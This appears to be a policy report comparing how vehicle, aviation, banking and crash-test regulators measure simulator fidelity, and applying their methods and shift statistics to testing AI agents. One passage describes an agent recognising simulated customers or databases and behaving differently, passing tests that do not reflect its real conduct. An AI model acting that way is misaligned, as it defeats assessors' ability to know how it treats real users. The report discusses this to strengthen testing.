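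The draft guidance said the purpose of these tests was to check that the manufacturer's testing was "trustworthy". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed "accurate" instead, with an exception for road tests, which nobody can repeat exactly. The difference matters because the shuttle's manufacturer could report an accurate result for every test it ran and still have left out the dark car park.

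SAE addressed this problem in another proposal. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor who noticed a missing situation could ask the manufacturer for more evidence or vary the manufacturer's tests to see whether they were representative. Both sides would first agree on how to do the extra tests. This agreement would protect the manufacturer from endless requests, but could give it some influence over how its own work is checked.

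Under an August 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer would repeat any test in which the assessor found an apparent failure. If the manufacturer found the same failure, it would have to develop a remedy and show evidence of it. If it didn't, the two would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. The summary of the proposal doesn't mention what happens if they can't agree.

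### Reporting after approval

Unlike the AI rules in the previous section, the EU regulation requires the manufacturer to report to the authority every year on how its vehicles have performed on the road and to demonstrate, among other things, that this performance shows "no inconsistencies" with the safety performance assessed before they went on the market. The manufacturer reports events per hour of operation or per kilometre, so the authority can compare rates instead of raw counts.

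The European Commission's rules require manufacturers to report more serious events before the annual report. A manufacturer must report a collision without delay if, for example, someone needs medical help or an airbag goes off. It has a month to report certain other problems, such as a vehicle operating outside its envelope or failing to stop safely when it needed to.

These duties could show that a simulator was wrong, but the Commission doesn't define "inconsistency". If the shuttle's manufacturer predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 kilometres and its vehicles made two, the manufacturer might attribute the difference to an unusually busy year. Without a set tolerance, the authority would have to argue about each case.

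The UN texts also require reports after release, and GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance with report templates and thresholds for critical events. But Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". This is a serious weakness because the rules depend on monitoring to catch what the tests missed.

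### Objections from industry and consumer groups

NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global technical regulation in January 2026, before the forum settled the final wording. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, supported the text overall but considered its simulation rules far too prescriptive, since they extended to the qualifications of individual employees. It also complained that the rules set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer might never know when it had tested enough.

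These criticisms are compatible, because rules can specify in detail who runs a simulator and which documents they keep without specifying how accurate the simulator has to be. The EU's Part 4 has the same problem. Its checks would probably catch careless work, but a careful manufacturer with a mediocre simulator could complete every step and still not know whether the simulator would pass.

MEMA also found that the draft lacked clear criteria for when regulators should accept simulation results. Yet it asked NHTSA not to set thresholds for simulation in a future American rule, and preferred non-binding guidance. It argued that simulators are still developing and different parts of a vehicle need different kinds of models, so an early threshold might favor one technology. This argument has some merit, but guidance without thresholds leaves suppliers with the uncertainty that MEMA complained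 about.

The carmakers also doubted that regulators could assess safety cases in the depth that the draft called for. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation said that no country yet has the technical capacity to do so, and that different countries might judge the same simulation differently. It suggested that an audit of the manufacturer's tests might replace confirmatory testing. An audit would be cheaper, but an auditor who only reads test records would have no independent measurements to check them against.

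Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, had almost the opposite concern and argued that NHTSA would need objective criteria and independent assessment to prevent safety cases from becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked for the number of miles that vehicles had driven themselves, because crash counts are hard to interpret without it. The argument for independent assessment is particularly strong when the law lets the manufacturer set the tolerance, because without outside review the company alone decides how far that tolerance protects the public.

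Regulators can still make the rules more specific. China's representative told the UN working group that the country's own regulation was based on the draft but had additional and more detailed provisions. The drafting group has also asked to keep amending both UN texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What would carry over to AI agents?

Much of the simulation handbook would work for the retailer's customer-service agent. The firm could record which version of the agent it tested, which language model played the customers and how it set up the imitation database. It could examine the refund tool more closely than the one that looks up opening hours. For a sensitivity analysis, it could slow down the database or switch the simulated customers to another language, and see which caused the largest number of wrongful account changes.

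The retailer could also validate some of its simulated tools much as a carmaker validates a model of the brakes. It could send the same 1,000 requests to the imitation database and to a secure copy of the real one, and count how often the answers differ. It might then use the simulator only for the kinds of request on which the two agree.

The Commission's expectation that a simulator will perform in the same way outside its validation scenarios is much harder to meet with simulated customers. An engineer who has tested the shuttle at 20 and 30 km/h can use the formula for stopping distance to predict fairly well what will happen at 25. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how an agent responds to an impatient customer. If the retailer validated its simulator on complaints about late parcels, it would have little basis for assuming the simulator was also accurate for a dispute between two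 relatives who share an account.

Vehicle regulators already face a smaller version of this problem, because pedestrians and other drivers don't follow a formula either. The Commission lists interaction with road users as something a manufacturer may need to validate, but gives no special method for it. A shuttle can often respond to an unpredictable pedestrian by slowing down and keeping its distance. The retailer's agent deals mostly with what customers write, so the firm would need many more comparisons with real conversations.

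Confirmatory testing would also need different rules. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of conversations, and the retailer and the assessor each run the same 100 conversations. Each has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Nearly half the time, one would see a mistake and the other none, although both had tested the same agent correctly. Under the August 2026 proposal for vehicles, they would have to meet to discuss a discrepancy caused only by chance. For agents, the two sides should compare failure rates over many runs.

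A shuttle doesn't brake harder because it is on a test track, unless its makers have programmed it to, so a track test is a real check on the simulator. But even in a well-run test, an agent may recognise that a customer or a database is artificial and behave differently as a result. It could then pass both the retailer's tests and the assessor's, with matching results that don't reflect how it behaves with real customers. The Commission's requirement to compare performance before and after release would therefore matter even more for agents than for cars.

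## Which regulators have put numbers on fidelity?

The EU lets the maker of a driverless shuttle propose how closely its simulator must match reality. Aviation regulators and the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, set the numbers themselves. So does Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe. It is not a regulator, but manufacturers follow its test rules because they care about its ratings.

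### Flight simulators

An experienced airline pilot can qualify on a new type of airliner entirely in a simulator, then fly the real one for the first time with passengers aboard and an instructor in the next seat. Aviation regulators therefore rely on simulators to assess pilots about as heavily as an AI regulator would rely on test environments to assess AI agents.

In Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts full flight simulators into levels A to D, with D the most demanding. For each level, it specifies minimum equipment, objective tests and the tasks that pilots may practise. European rules use the same letters and tie them to the pilot's experience. To skip training flights in the real aircraft, a pilot needs 1,500 hours (or 250 flights) on comparable airliners if the simulator is level C, but only 500 hours (or 100 flights) if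 it is level D. An AI regulator could similarly approve a smaller next stage when a test is less realistic.

To get a simulator approved, its operator compiles a *qualification test guide*. The reference data usually come from the aircraft's manufacturer, which flies an aeroplane full of instruments and records what the pilot did with the controls and how the aeroplane responded. The operator reproduces the same conditions in the simulator and plots the two responses together. Part 60 sets a tolerance for each test, for example:

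- In a normal climb, the airspeed must be within 3 knots of the real one, and the rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute.
- The stall warning must come within 3 knots of the speed at which it comes in the real aircraft.
- If the pilot disturbs the aeroplane and lets go, it slowly rises and sinks in a wave called a phugoid. The length of each wave must be within 10%, so if the real one takes 60 seconds, the simulated one must take 54 to 66.
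- The radius of the tightest turn on the ground must be within 3 feet or 20%.

Where a test has two tolerances for the same quantity, the operator may normally use the looser one. But if the reference data come from the manufacturer's engineering simulation instead of a real flight, the operator may use only a fraction of the usual tolerance. This is sensible because the simulation has its own errors. An AI developer that checked its simulated customers against another set of simulated customers should face the same restriction.

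Pilots who know the aircraft also fly the simulator and judge whether it handles, looks and sounds right. Their judgement is subjective, but it can catch a fault that none of the measurements cover.

To keep a simulator approved, the operator runs the full set of objective tests every year, in quarterly batches, and FAA inspectors return periodically to check. If a part breaks, the simulator can still be used, but not to train manoeuvres that need that part, and the operator normally has 30 days to fix it. A simulator that fails more seriously can lose its qualification.

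For years, even level D flight simulators, the top grade, had mostly been checked only up to the first signs of a stall. In 2009 the crew of a Colgan Air flight lost control near Buffalo after the aeroplane stalled, and 50 people died. Congress responded with a law that led to compulsory stall training, and in 2016 the FAA added requirements for modelling the aircraft beyond the first signs of a stall and for validating its stall characteristics. A simulator now needs specific approval for full-stall training, because a level D rating was evidence of fidelity only in the conditions that had been compared with the real aircraft.

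### Does a more realistic simulator train better pilots?

The tolerances show how closely a simulator resembles an aeroplane, but not how well pilots fly after training in it, which depends on *transfer of training*.

The best-studied example is the moving platform, one of the most expensive parts of a full flight simulator. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas, 1992) pooled 26 experiments and found that, for jet pilots, adding simulator training to aircraft training usually improved results, but the motion contributed little. Later, Judith Bürki-Cohen and colleagues at the US transport department's Volpe Center trained airline pilots to handle engine failures, some with the platform on and others with it off, then tested them all with it on. The two groups did not differ in any way that would have mattered in operation.

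That final test was also in a simulator, so it is weaker evidence than a test in the air. *Training Effectiveness of Whole Body Flight Simulator Motion* (De Winter, Dodou and Mulder, 2012) pooled the experiments and did find a benefit from motion, though mainly for beginners. The value of this kind of realism therefore seems to depend on who is training and for what. Kadian and colleagues similarly found that, for robots, photorealistic rooms mattered less than how the simulator handled a robot hitting a wall.

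EASA, the EU aviation agency, is replacing its fixed types and levels of flight simulator with a "capability signature", a list of the simulator's features with a fidelity level for each. *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* describes the new framework, which applies from 30 April 2028. Training organisations may then choose a device by the fidelity that a particular task needs. For example, a cheap trainer with an exact copy of the cockpit might be suitable for practising checklists but not for crosswind landings.

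This would suit AI better than a single grade. The retailer's test environment might have a nearly perfect copy of the refund tool but very unconvincing customers. It would then be good evidence about whether the agent fills in refund forms correctly, but not about whether someone can talk it into a refund they aren't owed. The drawback is complexity. A draft of EASA's new *Certification Specifications for Flight Simulation Training Devices (CS-FSTD)* (2026) runs to 508 pages. Specifying realistic customers could be harder, because their behaviour is far less well understood than that of aeroplanes.

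### Bank models: comparing two calculations

Banks have to hold capital, their own money, to absorb losses when market prices move. A bank can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor agrees, with its own model. The model usually produces a lower figure, so the bank has an incentive to use one that understates its risks. An AI developer has a similar incentive to use a test its system will pass.

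The Basel Committee sets international standards for countries to write into law. *Internal models approach*, a chapter of its rulebook, contains two tests of a risk model's fidelity. The *profit-and-loss attribution test* checks whether the model values a trading desk's positions in nearly the same way as the bank's main pricing system. *Backtesting* checks whether the model's loss predictions come true.

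For the attribution test, the bank calculates two figures for each desk every trading day. It first revalues the positions the desk held at the end of the previous day, using today's prices and the pricing models behind its reported profits. This gives the *hypothetical* profit or loss, which is the reference. It then values the same positions with its risk model, which may leave out some causes of price changes or treat them more crudely. Because the positions are fixed, trades made during the day can't affect the comparison.

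The bank collects these pairs for 250 trading days and calculates two statistics. The first is the *Spearman correlation*, which measures how similarly the two systems rank the days from worst to best. Here is an invented example with only five days, in thousands of pounds:

| Day | Pricing system | Rank | Risk model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +40 | 5 | +30 | 5 |
| Tuesday | −25 | 2 | −10 | 3 |
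| Wednesday | +10 | 4 | +12 | 4 |
| Thursday | −60 | 1 | −35 | 1 |
| Friday | +5 | 3 | −15 | 2 |

The ranks differ by one each on Tuesday and Friday, so the squared differences add up to 2. With *n* days and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). For these five days, that is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Identical rankings would give 1.

If the risk model halved every profit and loss, it would still rank the days correctly and score 1 on the first statistic. The second, the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* (KS) statistic, can detect this error. For each amount of profit or loss, the bank finds the share of days on which each system produced that result or a worse one. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares across all amounts. Suppose the gap is largest at a loss of £50,000, which the pricing system reached or exceeded on 40 of the 250 days and the risk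 model on 15. The shares are 0.16 and 0.06, so the statistic is 0.10.

A desk is in the green zone if its correlation is above 0.80 and its KS statistic is below 0.09. It is in the red zone if its correlation is below 0.70 or its KS statistic is above 0.12. All other desks are amber. The desk in the example would be amber because of its KS statistic, however good its correlation. For a desk whose results follow a bell curve, the model that halves everything would have a KS statistic of about 0.16, well into the red zone.

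A red desk must use the standard formula. It can return to its model only after reaching the green zone and meeting the backtesting requirements over the previous 12 months. An amber desk may keep its model, but with a capital surcharge. Without the amber zone, a small difference due to chance near a threshold could determine whether a desk kept its model.

The law behind these numbers is about as vague as AI law. The EU's version is meant to ensure that the two sets of values are "sufficiently close", according to a technical standard on EUR-Lex, while the AI Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative". Banking regulators then chose statistics and thresholds to define "sufficiently close", but AI regulators haven't yet done the same for "sufficiently representative".

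### Bank models: checking the predictions

The attribution test compares one calculation with another, so both could be wrong about the future in the same way. Backtesting compares the model's predictions with the losses that followed. Each day the model predicts the *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. A correct model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days.

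A bank is in the green zone with up to four exceptions across the whole bank, the amber zone with five to nine and the red zone with ten or more. It multiplies its modelled risk by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. For example, a bank with modelled risk of £100 million and seven exceptions has a multiplier of 1.83, so this part of its requirement is £183 million instead of the £150 million it would be in the green zone.

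Individual trading desks have separate limits. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, has to use the standard formula. The Basel Committee also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't produce the figures for it, so a bank can't improve its score by losing the data for bad days. AI regulators could adopt the same rule and count a test run that crashed or went missing as a failure unless the developer could show otherwise.

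Even with a year of daily data, backtesting often misses an error of a factor of 2. If exceptions are independent, a model has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone even when losses exceed its predictions on 2% of days, twice as often as they should. A correct model has an 11% chance of at least five exceptions in a year, which would put the bank in the amber zone by bad luck. The Basel Committee allows for this by treating amber as a reason for doubt rather than as proof that the model is wrong.

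### Why regulators have suspended the attribution test

By late 2026, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted or proposed rules under which, for three years, failing the attribution test would not automatically affect a bank's capital.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), adopted on 4 June, makes the test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029. The Commission says that several desks had trouble passing, though the failures were "not necessarily" the result of deficient models, and that it didn't want to put EU banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the measure in August. The EBA had suspended its planned comparison of banks' new models until it was clear how many banks would use them.

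The Bank of England plans to introduce the new internal-model rules on 1 January 2028. Its regulatory arm has proposed monitoring the attribution test for three years instead of one, to gather enough data to confirm where the thresholds should be. The American agencies announced their proposal in March in the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). The law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that a desk in the red zone could keep its model during the first three years, but a desk that failed backtesting would lose it immediately.

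A good model might fail the test if the desk is well hedged. Such a desk holds positions that nearly cancel out, so its daily profits and losses are tiny. Differences of a few hundred pounds between the two systems can then change how the days rank by profit or loss, even though such sums would hardly affect the bank. The Basel Committee had already replaced the test's original statistics in 2019, partly because they made it too hard for well-hedged desks to pass. A safe AI agent would create a similar problem, because if it makes only a few serious mistakes in each environment, the two rates of serious mistakes can differ a lot by chance.

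The delay may not be enough to get the models widely used. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the temporary relief had done little to encourage European banks to use the models. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that participants at a workshop that month discussed further changes to the attribution test.

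Numerical tolerances can still be useful despite this history. Backtesting, a much simpler test of whether a bank lost more than predicted, still has consequences under the American proposal. But the Basel Committee had 250 observations a year for every desk, and regulators still doubted its thresholds seven years after it had finalised them. The first thresholds for AI agents will probably be wrong too, so regulators should expect to revise them and be slow to impose bans based on them.

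### Crash simulations

A physical crash test destroys a car, so Euro NCAP can run only a few for each model. A manufacturer might then design the car for those exact crashes. Euro NCAP's virtual testing addresses this by adding simulated crashes, for example with other impact conditions or seating positions.

The manufacturer first simulates a crash that has also been tested physically. Sensors in the dummy record curves, such as the acceleration of the head over a tenth of a second, and the simulation has to produce similar ones. Euro NCAP also checks the simulation for signs of numerical error, such as energy appearing from nowhere. The other simulated crashes can count towards the rating only after the simulation passes these checks. If the match is poor, the car can lose points, but the manufacturer can still sell it.

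An international technical specification, ISO/TS 18571, turns the similarity of two curves into a score between 0 and 1. It combines four parts:

- *Corridor* (40% of the score) measures how far apart the curves are at each moment.
- *Phase* (20%) measures whether one curve runs early or late.
- *Magnitude* (20%) compares the sizes of the curves after correcting for timing.
- *Slope* (20%) compares how steeply they rise and fall.

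For the corridor part, a difference of up to 5% of the real curve's peak gets full marks, and a difference of more than 50% gets none. If the dummy's head acceleration peaks at 50 *g* (50 times the acceleration due to gravity) in the real test, the simulation gets full marks wherever it is within 2.5 *g* and none where it is more than 25 *g* away. Between those limits the mark falls quickly, so a difference of 10 *g* gets ((25 − 10)/(25 − 2.5))², or 0.44.

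Suppose a simulated curve scores 0.85 for corridor, 0.95 for phase, 0.90 for magnitude and 0.60 for slope. The total is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) = 0.83. Under ISO/TS 18571, a score above 0.94 is excellent, above 0.80 is good, above 0.58 is fair, and anything lower is poor. These grades are general, and Euro NCAP's protocols determine which curves count and the scores they need.

The simulated curve in this example is "good" despite its weak slope, because the other parts make up for it. The attribution test doesn't allow this, since a desk needs both statistics to be green. The separate tolerances for flight simulators don't allow it either. An average is reasonable when the parts describe one physical event. It would be risky for an AI test environment, where a high average from perfect copies of nine tools could hide a tenth that never refuses an invalid request. Singh and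 colleagues' rule of taking the lowest grade would be safer there.

### What an AI regulator could compare

All of these numbers depend on a choice of what to compare the simulation with. Aviation uses recordings from instrumented aircraft, banks use the pricing system behind their accounts, and Euro NCAP uses physical crash tests. AI regulators rarely have an equivalent. For the retailer's agent, the nearest one is its supervised pilot.

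Even that is a worse reference than a flight test. An engineer can feed the same control movements into the simulator and compare its response with the aircraft's second by second. The retailer could give its agent a real customer's first message again, but if the agent replied differently, the customer's recorded second message might no longer make sense. The retailer would have to compare rates across many conversations instead of matching individual ones.

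The other regimes also chose a few measurements that matter for the decision, such as stall speed, daily losses or the acceleration of a dummy's head. For the retailer's agent, wrongful account changes and wrongful refunds are obvious candidates, and a regulator and the firm could agree on them this year. For a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, nobody has agreed on a list, and a short one would leave out most of what could go wrong.

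AI regulators are furthest behind in requiring repeat comparisons between the test and deployment. Banks calculate their figures every trading day, simulator operators rerun their tests every year, and Euro NCAP needs new evidence for each new model of car. The six-monthly risk reports under the EU's code for general-purpose AI needn't include a new comparison. Flight-test data remain useful for decades because an airliner keeps flying in much the same way. A new version of the language model, or a change to its instructions or tools, could make the retailer's comparison out of date overnight.

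The British plan for the attribution test is a precedent for collecting such comparisons for a few years before setting a limit. In the retailer's case, the regulator could already require a new comparison every quarter and after every major change.

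## How can the distance between test and deployment be measured?

The retailer could compare its test conversations with real ones by their inputs (what customers ask for and what the tools return) or by their results (how often the agent makes each kind of mistake). Inputs are much easier to collect, because the retailer has records of what customers asked its staff for in the years before it had an agent. A serious mistake by the agent might take months to turn up.

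Statisticians have several ways to measure the distance between two sets of inputs. These distances can show that a test is out of date, and a tester can correct for some differences with simple arithmetic, but a small distance doesn't show that an agent is safe.

### Three kinds of shift

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a setting by the probability *p*(*x*, *y*) of meeting an input *x* whose right response is *y*. This probability equals both *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*) and *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x*|*y*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is right when the input is *x*. Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

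In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) doesn't. For example, real customers might dispute refunds more often than simulated ones, although the right way to handle a given dispute is the same.

In *label shift*, the frequency of outcomes, *p*(*y*), changes, while *p*(*x*|*y*) stays the same. Suppose 1% of the people who ask to change an account's email address are impostors in the test, but 5% are in deployment. The impostors write the same messages in both, but an ambiguous request is more likely to be fraud in deployment, so an agent tuned on the test would be too trusting.

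In *concept shift*, *p*(*y*|*x*) itself changes. If the retailer cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a customer who bought something three weeks ago may send the same message as before but should get a different answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind to handle, since no method can cope with arbitrary changes in which answers are correct.

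Releasing a system can also cause concept shift, as *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows for programs that inform decisions about people. If word spreads that the agent refunds anyone who mentions a damaged box, people whose boxes are fine will start to mention damage too. No test before release could include those messages in the right proportion, because the release prompts them.

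### Five measures of distance

The retailer's 200,000 simulated conversations included 160,000 routine ones and 40,000 disputed refunds. Suppose the real conversations in its records are split evenly between the two types. The test mix *P* is then 0.8 routine and 0.2 disputed, and the deployment mix *Q* is 0.5 of each.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of conversations. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common:

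TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)| = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how much one conversation reveals about where it came from. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to choose between the test and deployment, picks a conversation at random and tells you its type. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that you gain about the coin. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*:

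JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*x*) log₂(*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*))

Here it is about 0.07 bits out of a possible 1. Both measures consider only how often each situation occurs, not how different the situations are from each other.

*Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart the test and real inputs are. If each mix of inputs were a pile of earth, it would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Formally, it is the smallest possible average of *d*(*X*, *Y*), the distance between a test input *X* and a real input *Y*, over all ways of pairing the two sets. Suppose the simulated database always answers in 0.2 seconds, while the real one takes 5.2 seconds on 10% of calls and 0.2 seconds on the rest. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 seconds. If the slow calls took only 0.3 seconds, it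 would be 0.01 seconds, but total variation distance would be 0.1 in both cases.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses a similar pairing to measure concept shift. The method matches test inputs mainly with real inputs close to them, then compares the responses, so the tester needs the responses from deployment as well as the inputs.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a *kernel*, a function *k* that scores how similar two inputs are. If the two settings differ, inputs from the same setting should on average be more alike than inputs from different ones:

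MMD² = average *k* within the test + average *k* within deployment − 2 × average *k* between them

If *k* is 1 for two conversations of the same type and 0 otherwise, this is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18, so the MMD is about 0.42. The choice of kernel matters because, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes, some kernels give a distance of zero for settings that differ. For example, a kernel that compares only average message length would give zero for a test in which every message has 50 words and a deployment in which half have 10 and half have 90.

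The *classifier two-sample test* is the easiest to explain to a regulator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of test and real examples, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to recognise the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Check whether chance could explain that accuracy.

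If the settings are identical, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on *n* examples will be about 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√*n*). With 1,000 examples, guessing would beat 52.6% only about one time in 20. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, the test distinguished machine-learning papers on different topics in practically every trial. When both sets came from the same topic, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

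The best possible accuracy for a classifier that separates test conversations from real ones is ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A classifier given only the type of each conversation could label routine ones "test" and disputed ones "real", and would be right 65% of the time. A tester can also look at the examples the classifier labels most confidently to find out what distinguishes the simulation from deployment.

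A regulator shouldn't treat a failure to find a difference between test and deployment as proof that there is none. A firm would probably find no significant difference if it collected only 50 real conversations, and would almost certainly find one, however trivial, if it collected a million. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) reverses the burden of proof, as regulators do when they compare a generic drug with the original. The null hypothesis is that test and deployment differ by at least a set margin, and the firm needs enough evidence to reject it. The paper also offers a way to derive the margin from the size of difference the test can detect, but a regulator should avoid this option because a firm with less data would get a wider margin.

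### Correcting for a different mix

If a tester knows how the mix differs, it can correct the result by *reweighting*. The retailer's test produced 2 wrongful account changes in the 160,000 routine conversations and 6 in the 40,000 disputed refunds. These are rates of 1.25 and 15 per 100,000. With an even split, the expected rate is:

0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.1 per 100,000

That is about twice the rate of 4 that the firm measured, and the difference comes entirely from the mix.

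The same calculation works for any number of groups. Each test conversation gets a weight *w* = *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a routine one and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a disputed one. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on relatively few conversations. The *effective sample size* is a standard measure of the loss:

(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = (160,000 × 0.625 + 40,000 × 2.5)²/(160,000 × 0.625² + 40,000 × 2.5²)

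= 200,000²/312,500 = 128,000

The retailer ran 200,000 conversations, but by this measure they are equivalent to only 128,000. Even that figure is too high, because the formula is accurate only when mistakes vary about as much in both groups. Most of the mistakes were in the group with the larger weight, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 85,000 conversations with the right mix. A 95% interval for the reweighted rate runs from roughly 3 to 17 per 100,000, which includes the regulator's limit of 10, whereas the whole interval was below the limit before reweighting.

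Simulated conversations are cheap, so the retailer should also run more of them about disputed refunds. Reweighting is most useful when tests are expensive or the mix keeps changing, for example after Christmas. It also lets the retailer calculate when the result would stop being good enough. The expected rate reaches 10 when disputed refunds make up 64% of conversations, and the retailer could track that share from the first day of deployment.

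However, reweighting corrects only the mix. It assumes that simulated disputes are as difficult as real ones, which they may not be if the simulated customers never lie. It also can't make up for a situation that the test left out, because there would be no test conversations to reweight.

### What a distance can prove

The best-known theorem on this subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They wanted to know how well a classifier trained in one setting would do in another, such as a spam filter built on one group's email and used by someone else. The theorem covers yes-or-no answers, so for the retailer it could apply to a single decision, such as whether to approve an account change. With probability at least 1 − *δ*:

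deployment error ≤ test error + ½*D* + 4√((2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/*δ*))/*m*) + *λ*

- The *test error* is the share of wrong answers in the test.
- *D* is the distance between the two sets of inputs. Take two classifiers of the chosen kind and find how often they disagree in the test and how often in deployment. *D* is twice the largest gap between those two figures for any such pair, as estimated from samples. It is never larger than twice the total variation distance, because it ignores differences that couldn't affect any classifier of that kind.
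- The square-root term allows for having only *m* inputs from each setting. The *VC dimension*, *v*, measures how flexible that kind of classifier is, and a more flexible one needs more data.
- *λ* is the lowest combined error, test plus deployment, that any single classifier of that kind could achieve.

The firm can estimate *D* by training a classifier to separate test inputs from real ones, much as in the two-sample test. This doesn't require the right answers to any real requests. But *λ* depends on those answers, and a firm that had enough of them could measure the deployment error directly.

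Suppose the shorter refund period changes the right answer in 20% of conversations. Customers write the same messages, so *D* is 0. In each affected conversation, any classifier must be wrong either under the old policy or under the new one, so *λ* is at least 0.2. An agent that made no mistakes in the test could be wrong in 20% of real conversations, and comparing the messages would not reveal this.

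Ben-David and colleagues were mainly interested in cases where *λ* is small, and many later researchers have assumed it is. But *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that a popular method of making two settings look alike to a classifier leaves the best combined error much higher than an ordinary pre-trained network does. The retailer could make the same mistake by deleting purchase dates before comparing conversations, which would make the two sets look more alike but remove the information that determines who is owed a refund.

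Some later bounds avoid *λ*. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that instead uses the error from applying one setting's right answers in the other. That error is easier to interpret than *λ*, but the firm still needs to know the right answers in deployment to measure it.

For rare mistakes, even the terms a firm can observe are too large to be useful. With *m* = 200,000, *δ* = 0.05 and a very simple kind of classifier (*v* = 10), the square-root term is about 0.14, or 14,000 mistakes per 100,000, while the regulator's limit is 10 per 100,000. Total variation distance has the same problem. If the risk in each type of conversation stays the same, the overall rate can't differ between the two settings by more than this distance, but a distance of 0.3 allows a difference of 30,000 per 100,000. To guarantee that a measured rate of 4 per 100,000 would stay under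 10, the distance would have to be below 0.00006.

### Why large and small distances both mislead

Suppose the retailer's simulated customers never make spelling mistakes. A classifier could learn to tell their messages from real ones almost perfectly, so the distance would be close to its maximum. But if the agent understands misspelt words, this difference doesn't affect how often it changes the wrong account.

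Now suppose the simulation is perfect except that it omits conversations in which two relatives with the same name live at the same address. These make up 1 in every 10,000 real conversations, and the agent picks the wrong relative in half of them. Omitting them adds only 0.0001 to the total variation distance, but the test then misses 5 wrongful changes per 100,000 conversations. Counting them would raise the retailer's expected rate from 8.1 to 13.1, which is over the limit.

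The classifier test would be nearly useless here. Even if the classifier recognised every such case, its accuracy would rise by only 0.005 percentage points, and the retailer would need about 270 million conversations to have a 50% chance of detecting the increase. A person who thought of the problem and searched 30,000 real conversations for it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Staff who know the business can therefore be more useful than a better distance measure.

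Most of these distances also require testers to turn text into numbers, and the method they use affects the measured distance. The simplest method counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Another uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Requests to refund £190 and £210 would probably get very similar embeddings, although only the first is within the retailer's £200 limit.

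Language differences cause a similar problem. A multilingual embedding may represent an English request and its Chinese translation as nearly identical, which would hide the rise in errors that Liu and colleagues reported when agents received instructions in Chinese. Measuring how unfamiliar the text is might not predict the errors either, because all five models in their comparison made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much scarcer in training data. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate was 10% in English, 18% in Igbo and 49.5% in Chinese.

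*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures shift using the internal activity of the language model under test instead of an outside embedding. Across 192 comparisons of real prompts, it finds above-average shifts over time, between groups of users and between places. This method suits a firm monitoring one model, but it would be a poor way for a regulator to compare firms, because the scale would differ with each firm's model.

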